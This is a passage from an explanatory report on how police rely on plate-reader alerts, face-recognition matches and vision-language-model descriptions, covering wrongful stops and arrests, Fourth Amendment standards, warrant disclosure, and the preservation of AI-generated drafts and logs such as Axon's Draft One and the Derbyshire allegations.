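The count relies on news reports and court records, and drivers who are quickly released with an apology seldom contact a reporter or a lawyer. The proportion of stops involving guns is therefore probably higher in this count than among all mistaken stops. Other tallies can't simply be added to this one because the institute built on earlier lists from CBS News and EFF, and many cases appear in all three.

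The causes are also hard to classify. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, forced a mother and several children out of their vehicle at gunpoint, and the city later paid the family $1.9 million. The institute attributes the stop to a misread plate, but CBS News reports that police mistakenly matched the family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. EFF cites a study in which plate readers got the state wrong on one plate in ten, so this could be a machine error even if every character was right. An officer could still have noticed that the vehicle wasn't a motorcycle.

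The institute's growing list suggests that misreads usually come to light sooner than other mistakes. The four longest jail stays on it lasted from 12 to about 30 days, and the entries attribute none of them to a misread character. The longest stay after a misread was several hours, in Toledo. This makes sense, because officers can catch a misread by comparing it with the plate on the car, while nothing on Parra's car showed that police had the wrong one.

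Very few police departments publish how often alerts lead to mistaken stops. The institute found regular reports in only one place, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical period there, at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem.

### The dispute over Roseville

The Roseville Police Department in California checked 1,427 Flock alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of the alerts, or 71%. None of those misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

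Flock accepts that Roseville had problems but calls the installation there unusual. Carscoops' *This California City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the city used older cameras, mounted them higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and pointed them at the rear of vehicles. These conditions could well cause more misreads, but estimating how many would require a comparison with a standard installation. The errors also continued after the study period. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* describes a week in April 2025 when 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong.

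Roseville's procedure kept these errors from affecting drivers. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot-list plate and asks the agency that listed the plate whether the vehicle is still wanted. An officer must then find the vehicle and read its plate number to the dispatcher. Checking the photograph and the plate can reveal a misread, and calling the agency can reveal an outdated record. Neither check would have cleared Parra, whose car wasn't on a hot list.

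This much checking takes time, and dispatchers may start to expect errors. In Roseville, the software misread one resident's plate so often that dispatchers had memorized it. That made the false alerts easier to dismiss, but staff who have dismissed dozens of false alerts may also dismiss a correct one.

### What 93% accuracy could mean

The Institute for Justice reports that Flock claims to capture 93% of plates accurately. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that the company's claims have ranged from 93% to 99%. A Flock representative told a city council in Iowa that recognition was "about 90%". The security research firm IPVM found the same rate in a 2021 test, which Flock called flawed.

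These numbers may measure different things. Red Banyan, a public relations firm that advises public safety technology companies, lists three other Flock figures: over 98% for detecting a passing plate, over 96% for reading its characters and over 97% for identifying the state. It interprets the 96% as accuracy per character. If errors were independent, a seven-character plate would be read correctly about 75% of the time, well below 93%.

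If the 96% instead refers to whole plate numbers, the figures fit together better:

0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 0.93

In that case, 93% could be the share of plates read with both the right number and the right state. This is a guess, since Flock hasn't published how it measured any of these figures. The seven failures in 100 could also include plates that the camera missed, but the institute assumed that all seven were misreads when it estimated well over a billion wrong readings a month.

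Most misreads match nothing on a hot list, so no officer hears about them, but they still go into the database. A detective who later searches for the correct plate won't find the misread sighting, even if it would have confirmed someone's alibi.

### Why accurate software can produce mostly false alerts

Whichever figure is right, it doesn't measure how many alerts are correct. Wanted cars are so rare that even a very small error rate among other cars can produce as many false alerts as true ones. Suppose cameras read a million cars once each, and 100 of them are wanted. If the software detects 99% of the wanted cars and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others, it produces 99 true alerts and about 100 false ones.

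True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alerts: 999,900 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100

Share of alerts that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 100) ≈ 50%

An officer who receives an alert from this system has an even chance of stopping the wrong car. If only ten of the million cars were wanted, the system would produce about ten true alerts and still 100 false ones, so about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

The same calculation shows how Roseville's result could occur even if the software reads most plates correctly. If 100 cars per million are wanted, about 240 false alerts would make 71% of all alerts false, which is one false alert for roughly every 4,200 other cars. Jalopnik's headline says the cameras get plates right 29% of the time, but that figure is the share of alerts that were correct, not the share of plates read correctly.

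Police can also make the problem worse. The institute found cases in which officers put several variations of a plate on the hot list, partly to allow for misreads. Each extra entry can match another innocent driver. If officers entered all 2,600 plates that fit K?R 4??1, almost every alert would be about someone who had nothing to do with the robbery, even if the cameras read every plate correctly.

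### Wrongful arrests after face matches

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by ACLU attorneys Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face match. Nobody knows how many searches police have run, so the list can't provide an error rate. It is also incomplete, since it omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for alleged check fraud.

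In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a watch store. The ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn’t Commit* explains that software had found similarities between grainy store footage and his driver's license photo. The city later paid him $300,000.

Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Police had run gas station video through face recognition software and then shown the victim an old photo of Woodruff among pictures of other women. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the victim picked Woodruff's photo. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, and her attorney planned to appeal.

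In other cases, one organization passed a match to another without disclosing that it came from face recognition. A bank investigator looking for a woman who had impersonated account holders in Maryland sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

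Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, was in custody for about as long. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her $10 million lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective there. According to the complaint, an investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the photo from a suspect's fake identity card through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps as a match. The Fargo detective then requested a warrant. She was held partly for alleged probation violations in Tennessee, but she wasn't released until bank records showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

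A fake card adds another possible error, because even a perfect match identifies the person in the card's photo, who may not be the person carrying it. According to the complaint, Lipps and the woman in the surveillance footage had different builds, facial features and tattoos.

### Why "lead only" warnings failed

Many police departments instruct officers to treat a face match only as an investigative lead. Florence had such a policy when its detective sought Osorio's arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio sued, accusing the detective of relying on the match alone, and a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to continue in November 2026. The detective denies wrongdoing.

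Senior officers know that a face match is not probable cause. After police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon based partly on a face match, the sheriff of Jacksonville said he would kick an officer out of his office for offering him such a match as probable cause, Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports. But Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found officers calling uncorroborated results a "100% match".

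Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that police can compound a false face match by asking a witness to confirm it. The software searches for faces that resemble the culprit, so an innocent person it returns is likely to be a lookalike. If police put that person's photo in a lineup with people who look less like the culprit, the witness will probably choose it. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved such lineups.

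An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup 60% of the time. In an ordinary lineup, they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, so a pick is six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, they might pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.5. If the suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty before the lineup, an ordinary identification raises it to 40%. An identification after a software match raises it only to 14%, though the witness may sound just as certain.

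The warning fails because it calls for more evidence without specifying which evidence is independent of the match. Detroit adopted a more specific rule when it settled with Robert Williams. Its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Phone records, a receipt or proof that the suspect was in another state would be a better test, because the software didn't use them to choose the suspect.

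### How VLM descriptions differ

Officers can't detect a fabricated plate such as KMR 4271 with the roadside check that should have prevented the Toledo and Sherwood arrests, because the plate on the owner's car matches the report. The same was true in Parra's case, where the proof of the mistake was in the original camera record and in evidence of where the car had been. So officers have to look at the camera frame from the robbery before they look for the owner.

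Checking the vehicle register gives investigators another chance to catch an error. If KMR 4271 belongs to a white pickup, it can't be the dark sedan in the footage. But this check catches only some errors. If just one in 20 of the 2,600 possible plates belonged to a dark sedan, 130 cars would still fit. An innocent owner of one of those cars would look more suspicious after the check.

A witness may be more useful after a made-up plate than after a face match. The plate leads police to its owner regardless of whether that person looks like the robber, so a fair lineup has a good chance of clearing the owner. This advantage disappears if the VLM also described the robber's face and clothes and police used that description to choose among several car owners, because they would then be showing the witness a lookalike, as they would after a face match.

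The calculation for rare targets applies directly when a VLM monitors many cameras for a person or an event. Even the most cautious model in the VESSI study wrongly answered Yes to seven in 10,000 questions about ordinary footage, seven times the false-match rate in the plate-reader example. The calculation doesn't apply when a detective asks about one frame already known to show the getaway car. The relevant rate in that case is how often the model completes an unreadable plate instead of leaving gaps, and neither Roseville's 71% nor Flock's 93% helps to estimate it.

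Roseville's method of checking would apply to VLM descriptions better than its numbers would. Staff could compare each alert with the photograph that produced it and count the mistakes. A department could check VLM descriptions the same way, as long as it keeps each answer with the frame it describes and counts a correct guess at an illegible character as an error.

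## When machine output can justify a stop, search or arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer may briefly stop a driver on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest, or a search of someone's home, normally requires probable cause. In *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an Ohio appeals court quotes the US Supreme Court's standard for search warrants, under which a judge makes a practical, common-sense decision about whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place.

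Both standards are far below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and courts decline to express them as percentages. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car containing cocaine after none of them would say whose it was. Officers may also rely on second-hand information, so an officer today can swear to a plate number that he never saw. LEAP (2026), an advocacy group, argues that courts required a witness with first-hand knowledge until a 1960 decision relaxed the rule.

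A license plate check can justify a stop even if police know nothing about the driver. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed an officer to stop a pickup because its registered owner had a revoked license, although the officer hadn't checked who was driving.

The plate reading in the robbery example falls far short of either standard. The frame shows K?R 4??1, which fits 2,600 plates. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that the getaway car was KMR 4271 is 1 in 2,600, or 0.04%. The VLM in the earlier example assigned the whole string a probability of 3.5%, but nobody had calibrated its probabilities. A judge who reads only "plate KMR 4271" will reasonably assume that the officer is almost certain of it.

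Courts have rarely had to decide how accurate machine output must be to justify a stop, search or arrest. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes the case law on AI surveillance as still young. Most of the license plate reader challenges it covers concern privacy, and federal courts have generally rejected them.

### Why guilty pleas make these standards matter

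In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. Courts therefore rarely test police reports under the stricter rules that apply at trial. Ferguson expects AI-assisted reports to have the most influence in misdemeanors and less serious felonies, which receive little investigation or grand jury scrutiny.

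Suppose police stop the owner of KMR 4271, search the car and find an illegal gun. The prosecutor offers to drop the robbery charge if the owner pleads guilty to possessing the gun. An owner who accepts normally gives up the right to challenge the stop, unless the agreement preserves it. Nobody then has much reason to look at the frame again. The only reason for the stop was a VLM's guess, but the case won't appear on any list of wrongful convictions because the owner did have the gun.

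### What an officer must check before a stop

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014) is the leading case on unverified plate alerts. It arose from a 2009 San Francisco stop in which a plate reader mistook a 3 for a 7. Sessions wrote for a federal appeals panel that a jury could find the stop unlawful. San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate on the car after an alert and to confirm that the plate was still wanted. An officer checked whether the misread number was still wanted, but nobody checked the plate on the car.

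A dispatcher also said that the wanted plate belonged to a gray GMC truck, while Denise Green was driving a dark Lexus. The sergeant who stopped her knew this. He had waited behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate, but had matched only its first three characters. He later admitted that reading the whole plate would have left him without reasonable suspicion.

The Innocence Project (2026) cites the case for the principle that an unconfirmed alert cannot support reasonable suspicion. That is slightly too strong, because the city didn't contest the point and the judges had no dispute to resolve. The decision also binds federal courts only in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. Still, a police force that trains officers to verify alerts would struggle to argue that verification is unnecessary.

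KMR 4271 would pass both San Francisco checks. An officer has to compare it with the original frame before anyone enters it in a database, and the entry should contain only the legible characters.

A mismatch between the car and the register may not help justify a stop either. San Francisco argued that the wrong make and color suggested stolen plates and so made the driver more suspicious. An officer who learns that KMR 4271 belongs to a white pickup could likewise conclude that the robber had switched plates. Sessions considered the mismatch a possible reason to investigate further, especially when the system often makes mistakes. Police have even more reason to suspect the reading first if a VLM filled in illegible characters.

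In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a stop based on another department's bulletin is unlawful if the officers who issued it lacked reasonable suspicion. So when a patrol officer stops a driver based on a colleague's signed report, the stop's lawfulness depends on what the colleague could see in the camera frame, even if the patrol officer reasonably trusted the report. If the driver sues, the patrol officer may still have a good-faith defence, which depends on what he had reason to believe.

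Green's case also concerned how officers carried out the stop. Pointing guns at a cooperative driver and handcuffing her can turn a stop into an arrest, which requires probable cause. Courts make exceptions when, for example, police know the suspect is armed or the stop closely follows a violent crime. The owner of KMR 4271 would have less protection than Green because police would be looking for a robber instead of a stolen car.

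### How police can show that a tool is reliable

The US Supreme Court considered a comparable problem in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). After a drug-detection dog signaled at the door of a truck, an officer searched the truck and found ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had required prosecutors to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

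Under *Harris*, a court can presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog after controlled testing, or if the dog has recently completed a training program that tested its ability to find drugs. The defendant can challenge the quality of the test and offer other evidence, including the dog's mistakes. The Court preferred controlled tests because the testers know which spots contain drugs. In the field, a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that someone has since removed.

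Testing a vision-language model on illegible plates serves the same purpose as including empty hiding places in a drug dog's test. The model should leave unreadable characters blank, and a test with only legible plates can't show whether it does. Police could satisfy the reasoning in *Florida v. Harris* by testing the version they use on similar frames and recording how often it makes up characters. A vendor's overall accuracy figure would be much weaker evidence.

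*Harris* is also less demanding than it may appear, because the Court didn't set a minimum accuracy and a good test result doesn't establish how likely a particular alert is to be correct. That likelihood also depends on how rare wanted cars are, as in the earlier plate-reader example, and a judge can't learn this from the test result.

### What a warrant application must tell the judge

Judges presume that a sworn warrant application is valid. But in *Generative Suspicion*, Resch advises defence lawyers to treat AI-assisted narratives as unreliable until someone traces every fact to its source. Courts haven't adopted this approach.

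*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets defendants challenge a warrant application, but the challenge is difficult to make. As Calabrese explains, the defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the statement was necessary for probable cause. At the resulting hearing, the defendant must prove the deception by a preponderance of the evidence. If the defendant succeeds, the judge removes the false material. If the rest doesn't establish probable cause, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence from the search.

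Omissions can count as false statements if the officer intended to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, describes a broader duty in Mother Jones' *The FBI’s Fulton County Raid Was Based on Debunked Claims* (2026), saying that an officer can't select facts that support probable cause and leave out those that cancel it. In the lawsuit over Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police did this by omitting from their application the poor quality of the image used for the face search and a plate-reader search indicating that Dillon's vehicles weren't in the county around the time of the incident.

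The most relevant recent ruling on a warrant application also involves face recognition. In February 2024, cameras recorded a fatal shooting on a Cleveland street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man whose build, hair, clothing and walk resembled the gunman's. They sent pictures of him from a shop's video to a regional intelligence center, which ran them through Clearview AI's face recognition software and reported a "likely match".

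In the application to search the man's apartment, a detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from the center. He didn't mention face recognition or the warning on the results, which described them as investigative leads that police should verify and should not use in court filings. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) adds that the face recognition search had returned at least eight photos, showing several people.

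The trial judge compared the center to an anonymous informant and excluded the evidence, which included a pistol. In September 2025 the appeals court reversed that decision but didn't approve the application. Calabrese wrote that the trial judge had failed to decide whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly made false statements, and whether the remaining facts were sufficient. The trial judge later excluded the evidence again, and the state filed a second appeal.

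That appeal depends partly on a fact the detective left out of the warrant application. Police had seen the man use a front entrance that, according to the state, leads only to the apartment they searched. The building contains several apartments, and the ACLU argues that only the supposed identification in the application connected the man to that one. Its argument is persuasive, because the judge could assess only the facts in the application. The police had much more evidence against this man than a face match, so a fuller application might well have succeeded.

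Ohio has another rule that fits AI descriptions better than *Franks* does. Under *State v. Castagnola* (2015), an officer may not hide a significant inference by presenting it as fact. An inference is more significant if it is directly relevant to probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. If the officer hid it intentionally or with conscious indifference, the court excludes the evidence. If the officer was negligent, the court removes the inference, adds the missing facts and reassesses probable cause.

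"Plate KMR 4271" is a hidden inference of this kind. It leads police directly to one person, and the officer can't explain how the VLM arrived at the M, the 2 and the 7. In an accurate application, the officer would say that they could read only K?R 4??1 in the frame, that 2,600 plates fit those characters, and that a named VLM supplied the rest. The officer would also report any test of the tool on similar frames, or say that there hasn't been one. Without other evidence against the owner, a judge should refuse the warrant.

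*Franks* works less well because it depends on the officer's state of mind. Ohio courts define recklessness as having serious doubts that a statement is true. An officer who looked at the smudge and still swore to an M may have had such doubts, but an officer who copied the VLM's answer without opening the frame may have had none. The rule can therefore treat the less careful officer more leniently. A warning on the screen weakens that officer's position, especially if the department has already seen the tool invent characters.

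### The good-faith argument

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can generally use evidence from an unconstitutional search if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. The Court reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that doing so deters very little when an officer reasonably trusted a judge.

*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this reasoning to police record-keeping. Officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring because a neighboring county's database listed a warrant for him. They found methamphetamine and a pistol, and then learned that a court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four, describing the database error as isolated negligence.

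An officer who searched the owner of KMR 4271 could similarly argue that he relied on a colleague's signed report, and perhaps on a judge's approval, and had no reason to know that a VLM had supplied three of the characters. If this was the department's first such error, a court would probably accept that argument and admit whatever he found.

*Herring*, however, protects an occasional mistake in a system that police have reason to trust. The majority wrote that police might be reckless to rely on a warrant database with systemic errors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had written in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) that police can't reasonably rely on a record system that has no mechanism for ensuring accuracy and routinely leads to false arrests. A department that has never tested its VLM on illegible plates has no basis for calling an invented plate number an isolated error.

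This reply is stronger against the department than against the officer on patrol, and it gets stronger over time. Roseville's police measured how often their plate alerts were wrong and required dispatchers to check them. A department that found a similar error rate for a VLM but kept putting its answers into warrant applications would struggle to claim good faith. But a department can avoid learning the error rate by not testing, so courts would have to treat the lack of testing as a failure in itself, which *Herring* allows but doesn't require.

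If the search finds nothing, there is no evidence to exclude, and the owner's remaining remedy is a lawsuit. Officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In Green's case, Sessions left the immunity question open because the parties disputed what the sergeant had reason to know. Cities don't have this immunity, but the person suing must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Routine use of an untested tool could count as such a policy or custom.

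### Rules that require other evidence

In the American states of Washington, Colorado and Maryland, a face match can't legally be the sole basis for probable cause. Virginia goes further and bars police from citing face matches in warrant applications, though defendants may use them as evidence of innocence. Police there must justify the warrant with other evidence, which avoids the dispute in Cleveland over how to describe the match.

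Under simpler laws that require only "other evidence" in addition to a face recognition match, police can count a witness's choice of the matched person's photo as corroboration. The ACLU (2024) raised this problem in support of Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit. The judge dismissed her case but wrote that face recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams addresses the loophole by requiring police to have independent evidence before they put a matched person in a photo lineup.

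These rules cover only face recognition, so police can act on a VLM's identification of a suspect by his jacket, tattoo or walk without meeting any of them. Virginia's 2025 plate-reader law is closer to the robbery example. Under that law, an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion, and officers must confirm the match or find independent grounds before a stop. But an officer who confirms that KMR 4271 matches the database satisfies the law without discovering the invented characters.

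The EU's 2016 directive on police data generally prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorizes them with safeguards. This could cover a VLM description as well as a face match. But an officer who reads the description and then orders an arrest has arguably made the decision himself, in which case the prohibition may not apply. In England and Wales, an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion. He may rely on a report from someone else, but an order from a superior isn't enough.

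A useful corroboration rule would require other evidence that does not come from the AI output. In a 2024 Minnesota order that the ACLU attached to its Cleveland brief, for example, a judge excluded a face match as unreliable but let the burglary case continue because an independent tip had also identified the defendant.

The same approach could make the lead in the robbery example usable. Suppose a witness who hasn't seen the VLM's answer remembers that the plate began with KM. That leaves 100 possible plates. If one in 20 belongs to a dark sedan, five cars remain, and each has a 20% chance of being the getaway car before police consider anything else. That would probably justify asking the five owners where they were, though an arrest would need more evidence, such as a phone record placing one of them near the shop.

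## Keeping and disclosing the recording, the AI draft and the logs

An officer who writes in a warrant application that the frame shows only K?R 4??1 can prove it by producing the frame. A defence lawyer who suspects that a VLM supplied the other three characters needs both the frame and the VLM's original answer. If police kept only the signed report, neither the officer nor the lawyer can prove their claim. Courts and police have well-established methods for preserving video, but far fewer rules for preserving the text that an AI system writes about it.

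### What a chain of custody proves

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. For the shop's video, it begins when an officer copies the file from the shop's recorder and notes the time, the device and how far its clock is off. Police storage software then keeps an access log of everyone who opens, copies or exports the file.

A hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, ties these entries to one particular file. One common method, SHA-256, produces a code usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so two different files have practically no chance of sharing one by accident. If a technician hashes the video on the day of the robbery and a lawyer gets the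 same code a year later, nobody has altered the file in between.

The hash can't reveal changes made before the technician first calculated it. If someone converts the video to another format or saves a single frame from it, the new file has a different hash, even if the picture looks identical. The frame the officer gave the VLM therefore needs its own hash, with a note of the video and the moment it came from.

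Since December 2017, two federal rules of evidence have let a party authenticate electronic records and copied data with a written certificate instead of calling a technician to testify. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that copied data match the original, usually by comparing hashes. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that the electronic process or system that generated a record produces an accurate result. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Rule 901 governs authentication more generally.

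The committee that drafted these rules explained their limits with the example of a defamatory web page. A certificate may establish that a printout shows the page as it appeared online, but the defendant can still argue that someone else wrote the statement.

### An intact file with a wrong plate in it

Suppose police handle the shop's video perfectly, and hash both the video and the signed report that contains "KMR 4271". A year later both hashes match, which proves that nobody has changed either file. But the M in the report is still a guess, and nothing documents how someone got from the video to the report.

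A certificate under Rule 902(13) wouldn't easily close that gap. A technician can certify that a recorder stores video correctly, but to certify the VLM's answer, someone would have to state that the system produces accurate results. Nobody can honestly say that about illegible plates without having tested the system on them. A certificate that the software ran normally and saved its answer wouldn't show that the answer was accurate.

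Running the VLM again is a poor substitute for keeping its original answer, because the new answer may differ. Some software always picks the model's most likely token, while other software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example, the model gave the whole string KMR 4271 a probability of about 3.5%, so with random picks, a second run has about a one in 28 chance of producing the same plate. An officer who honestly copied the plate from the screen could appear to have lied if an expert repeats the query and gets KHR 4861.

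If the software always picks the most likely token, running it again on the same input will usually give the same plate, though tiny rounding differences between computers can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely. But the vendor may have replaced the model since the first run, and few officers remember exactly how they worded a question months ago. A second run therefore can't prove that the officer made up the plate or that the plate is right.

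### The minimum record

Anyone who later checks an AI description needs seven items. The last column shows what could go unnoticed in the case of KMR 4271 if that item were missing.

| Item | Reason to keep it | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording | It is the best evidence of what the camera captured | Another frame shows the plate more clearly and rules out KMR 4271 |
| Exact frames, including cropped or enhanced versions | The VLM receives only a few images, which software may have altered | Enhancement software had already turned the smudge into an M |
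| Prompt | The wording affects the answer | The officer asked, "Is the plate KMR 4271?" |
| Model version and settings | An expert can test the same system | This version fills in illegible characters, or the software picked them at random |
| Raw output | It shows what the AI wrote before anyone edited it | The VLM added "partly illegible", and the officer left that out |
| Edits | They separate the officer's words from the model's | The VLM wrote K?R 4??1, and a person filled the gaps |
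| Reviewer's name | A lawyer can ask that person what they checked | Nobody compared the plate with the frame |

The raw output has to include every answer the VLM gave, not just the one in the report. Suppose the VLM returns KHR 4861, then KNR 4201, then KMR 4271 for the same plate, and the officer keeps the third because a local man with a robbery conviction owns that car. If only that answer is disclosed, it looks like a reading of the plate, even though the officer chose it for a reason that had nothing to do with the frame. Disclosing all three makes it obvious that the answer was a guess.

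A reviewer's name is also more useful alongside the access log. If the log shows that nobody opened the video between the VLM's answer and the officer's signature, the officer can't have checked the plate against the video during that time.

For report-drafting tools, the audio and the transcript take the place of the frames. With the false threat in the Australian draft, the transcript would show whether the speech-recognition software dropped the word "no" or the language model reversed a correctly transcribed sentence. A department would need to fix these two faults in different ways.

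Storage cost is a weak excuse for deleting the text. A 500-word draft is about 3 kilobytes, so a million drafts would take up around 3 gigabytes, roughly the size of an hour or two of high-definition video. Recordings are more expensive to keep, and many plate-reader systems delete images after some weeks. Police need to save the source image as soon as anyone relies on it, because a defendant may not have a lawyer until after the deletion date.

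### Draft One's missing first drafts

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on public records, user manuals and Axon's marketing. It found that the software saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed, leaving no record beyond the officer's memory of which sentences the AI had written.

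The logs did little to fill this gap. They recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but nothing about the text. Departments couldn't export a list of all the reports that officers had drafted with the tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

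Axon had better records of Draft One use than its customers did. When a journalist asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, an Axon representative first said there was no filter for finding them, but the company then exported the data from its internal tracking. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread. This had happened at least three times.

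Axon deliberately deleted the drafts. At a roundtable about Draft One, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He also said that deletion benefited customers because they didn't have to worry about extra copies. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody requires officers to save every version of a report as they type.

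The comparison is partly fair, because officers have always revised their reports and courts have managed without seeing every discarded sentence. But an officer who types a report writes both the draft and the final version, whereas a Draft One report includes text generated by a company's software. Some countries also require police to keep certain drafts. In England and Wales, the code of practice on criminal investigations requires police to keep a draft witness statement if it differs from the final version.

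Deleting the AI draft can hurt honest officers too. An officer who corrected eight mistakes and missed a ninth can't show how carefully he worked. EFF worries more that an officer who lied in a report could blame the false sentence on the AI, and nobody could disprove it.

In December 2025, EFF still described Draft One as erasing the first draft. Since January 2026, California agencies have had to keep first drafts, so those that use Draft One need a version that saves them or another way to copy the text before editing. It is unclear whether Axon has changed the product for customers in other states.

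### The Derbyshire allegations

A case in England shows why investigators may need these records. In June 2026, Derbyshire police announced a criminal investigation into one of their officers for allegedly using AI to create evidential material in several cases. The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The case is thought to be the first of its kind in Britain, according to a BBC report cited in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026). The force took the officer off frontline duties and later suspended him (Cedar News, *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England*, 2026).

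Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* attributes the more specific claims to unnamed sources. They allege that the detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material that would support charges. Prosecutors are reviewing rape convictions but haven't disclosed how many. At the time of that report, police had made no arrests and prosecutors had brought no charges. The allegations may turn out to be false or exaggerated.

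Suppose a victim's statement contains a threat that she never mentioned. The officer may have typed it himself, told the chatbot to add it, or asked for a plain summary and failed to notice that the model had added the threat. The finished statement looks the same in all three cases, although the first two could be crimes and the third may be only carelessness. The prompt, the raw output and the edits would usually show which of these happened. The victim's own recording or notes would show whether the threat was false.

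These records would also help with the convictions under review. If the force kept them, lawyers can compare the chatbot's text with the statements the court received. Otherwise, they may have to interview victims again about events from years ago.

TechSpot reports that a watchdog is separately investigating a senior Derbyshire detective who allegedly used Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026 to assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for drafting and summarizing, on condition that officers didn't enter operational, sensitive or personal data. Timestamps on the prompts could show whether the detective asked Copilot for reasons before or after making a decision, which the written justification wouldn't show.

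The head of PoliceAI, a national unit that oversees police use of AI in England and Wales, has asked some forces to pause using AI for court documents while the unit develops safeguards.

### What California and Utah require

Utah was the first American state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. Its law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on the report and a certification that the officer checked it for accuracy. California followed with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

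CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide for police leaders from a US research organization, sets out California's main requirements for police reports written with AI. A report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must review the report and sign it to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft and, according to CalMatters, must keep it for as long as the official report. The agency must also have an audit trail, which, according to Kiowa County Press, identifies who used the AI and any video or audio used for the report.

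An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analyzed, required the software to maintain the audit trail. The final law gives this duty to the police agency, which is an improvement because the agency can't excuse a missing record by saying its vendor's software doesn't create one.

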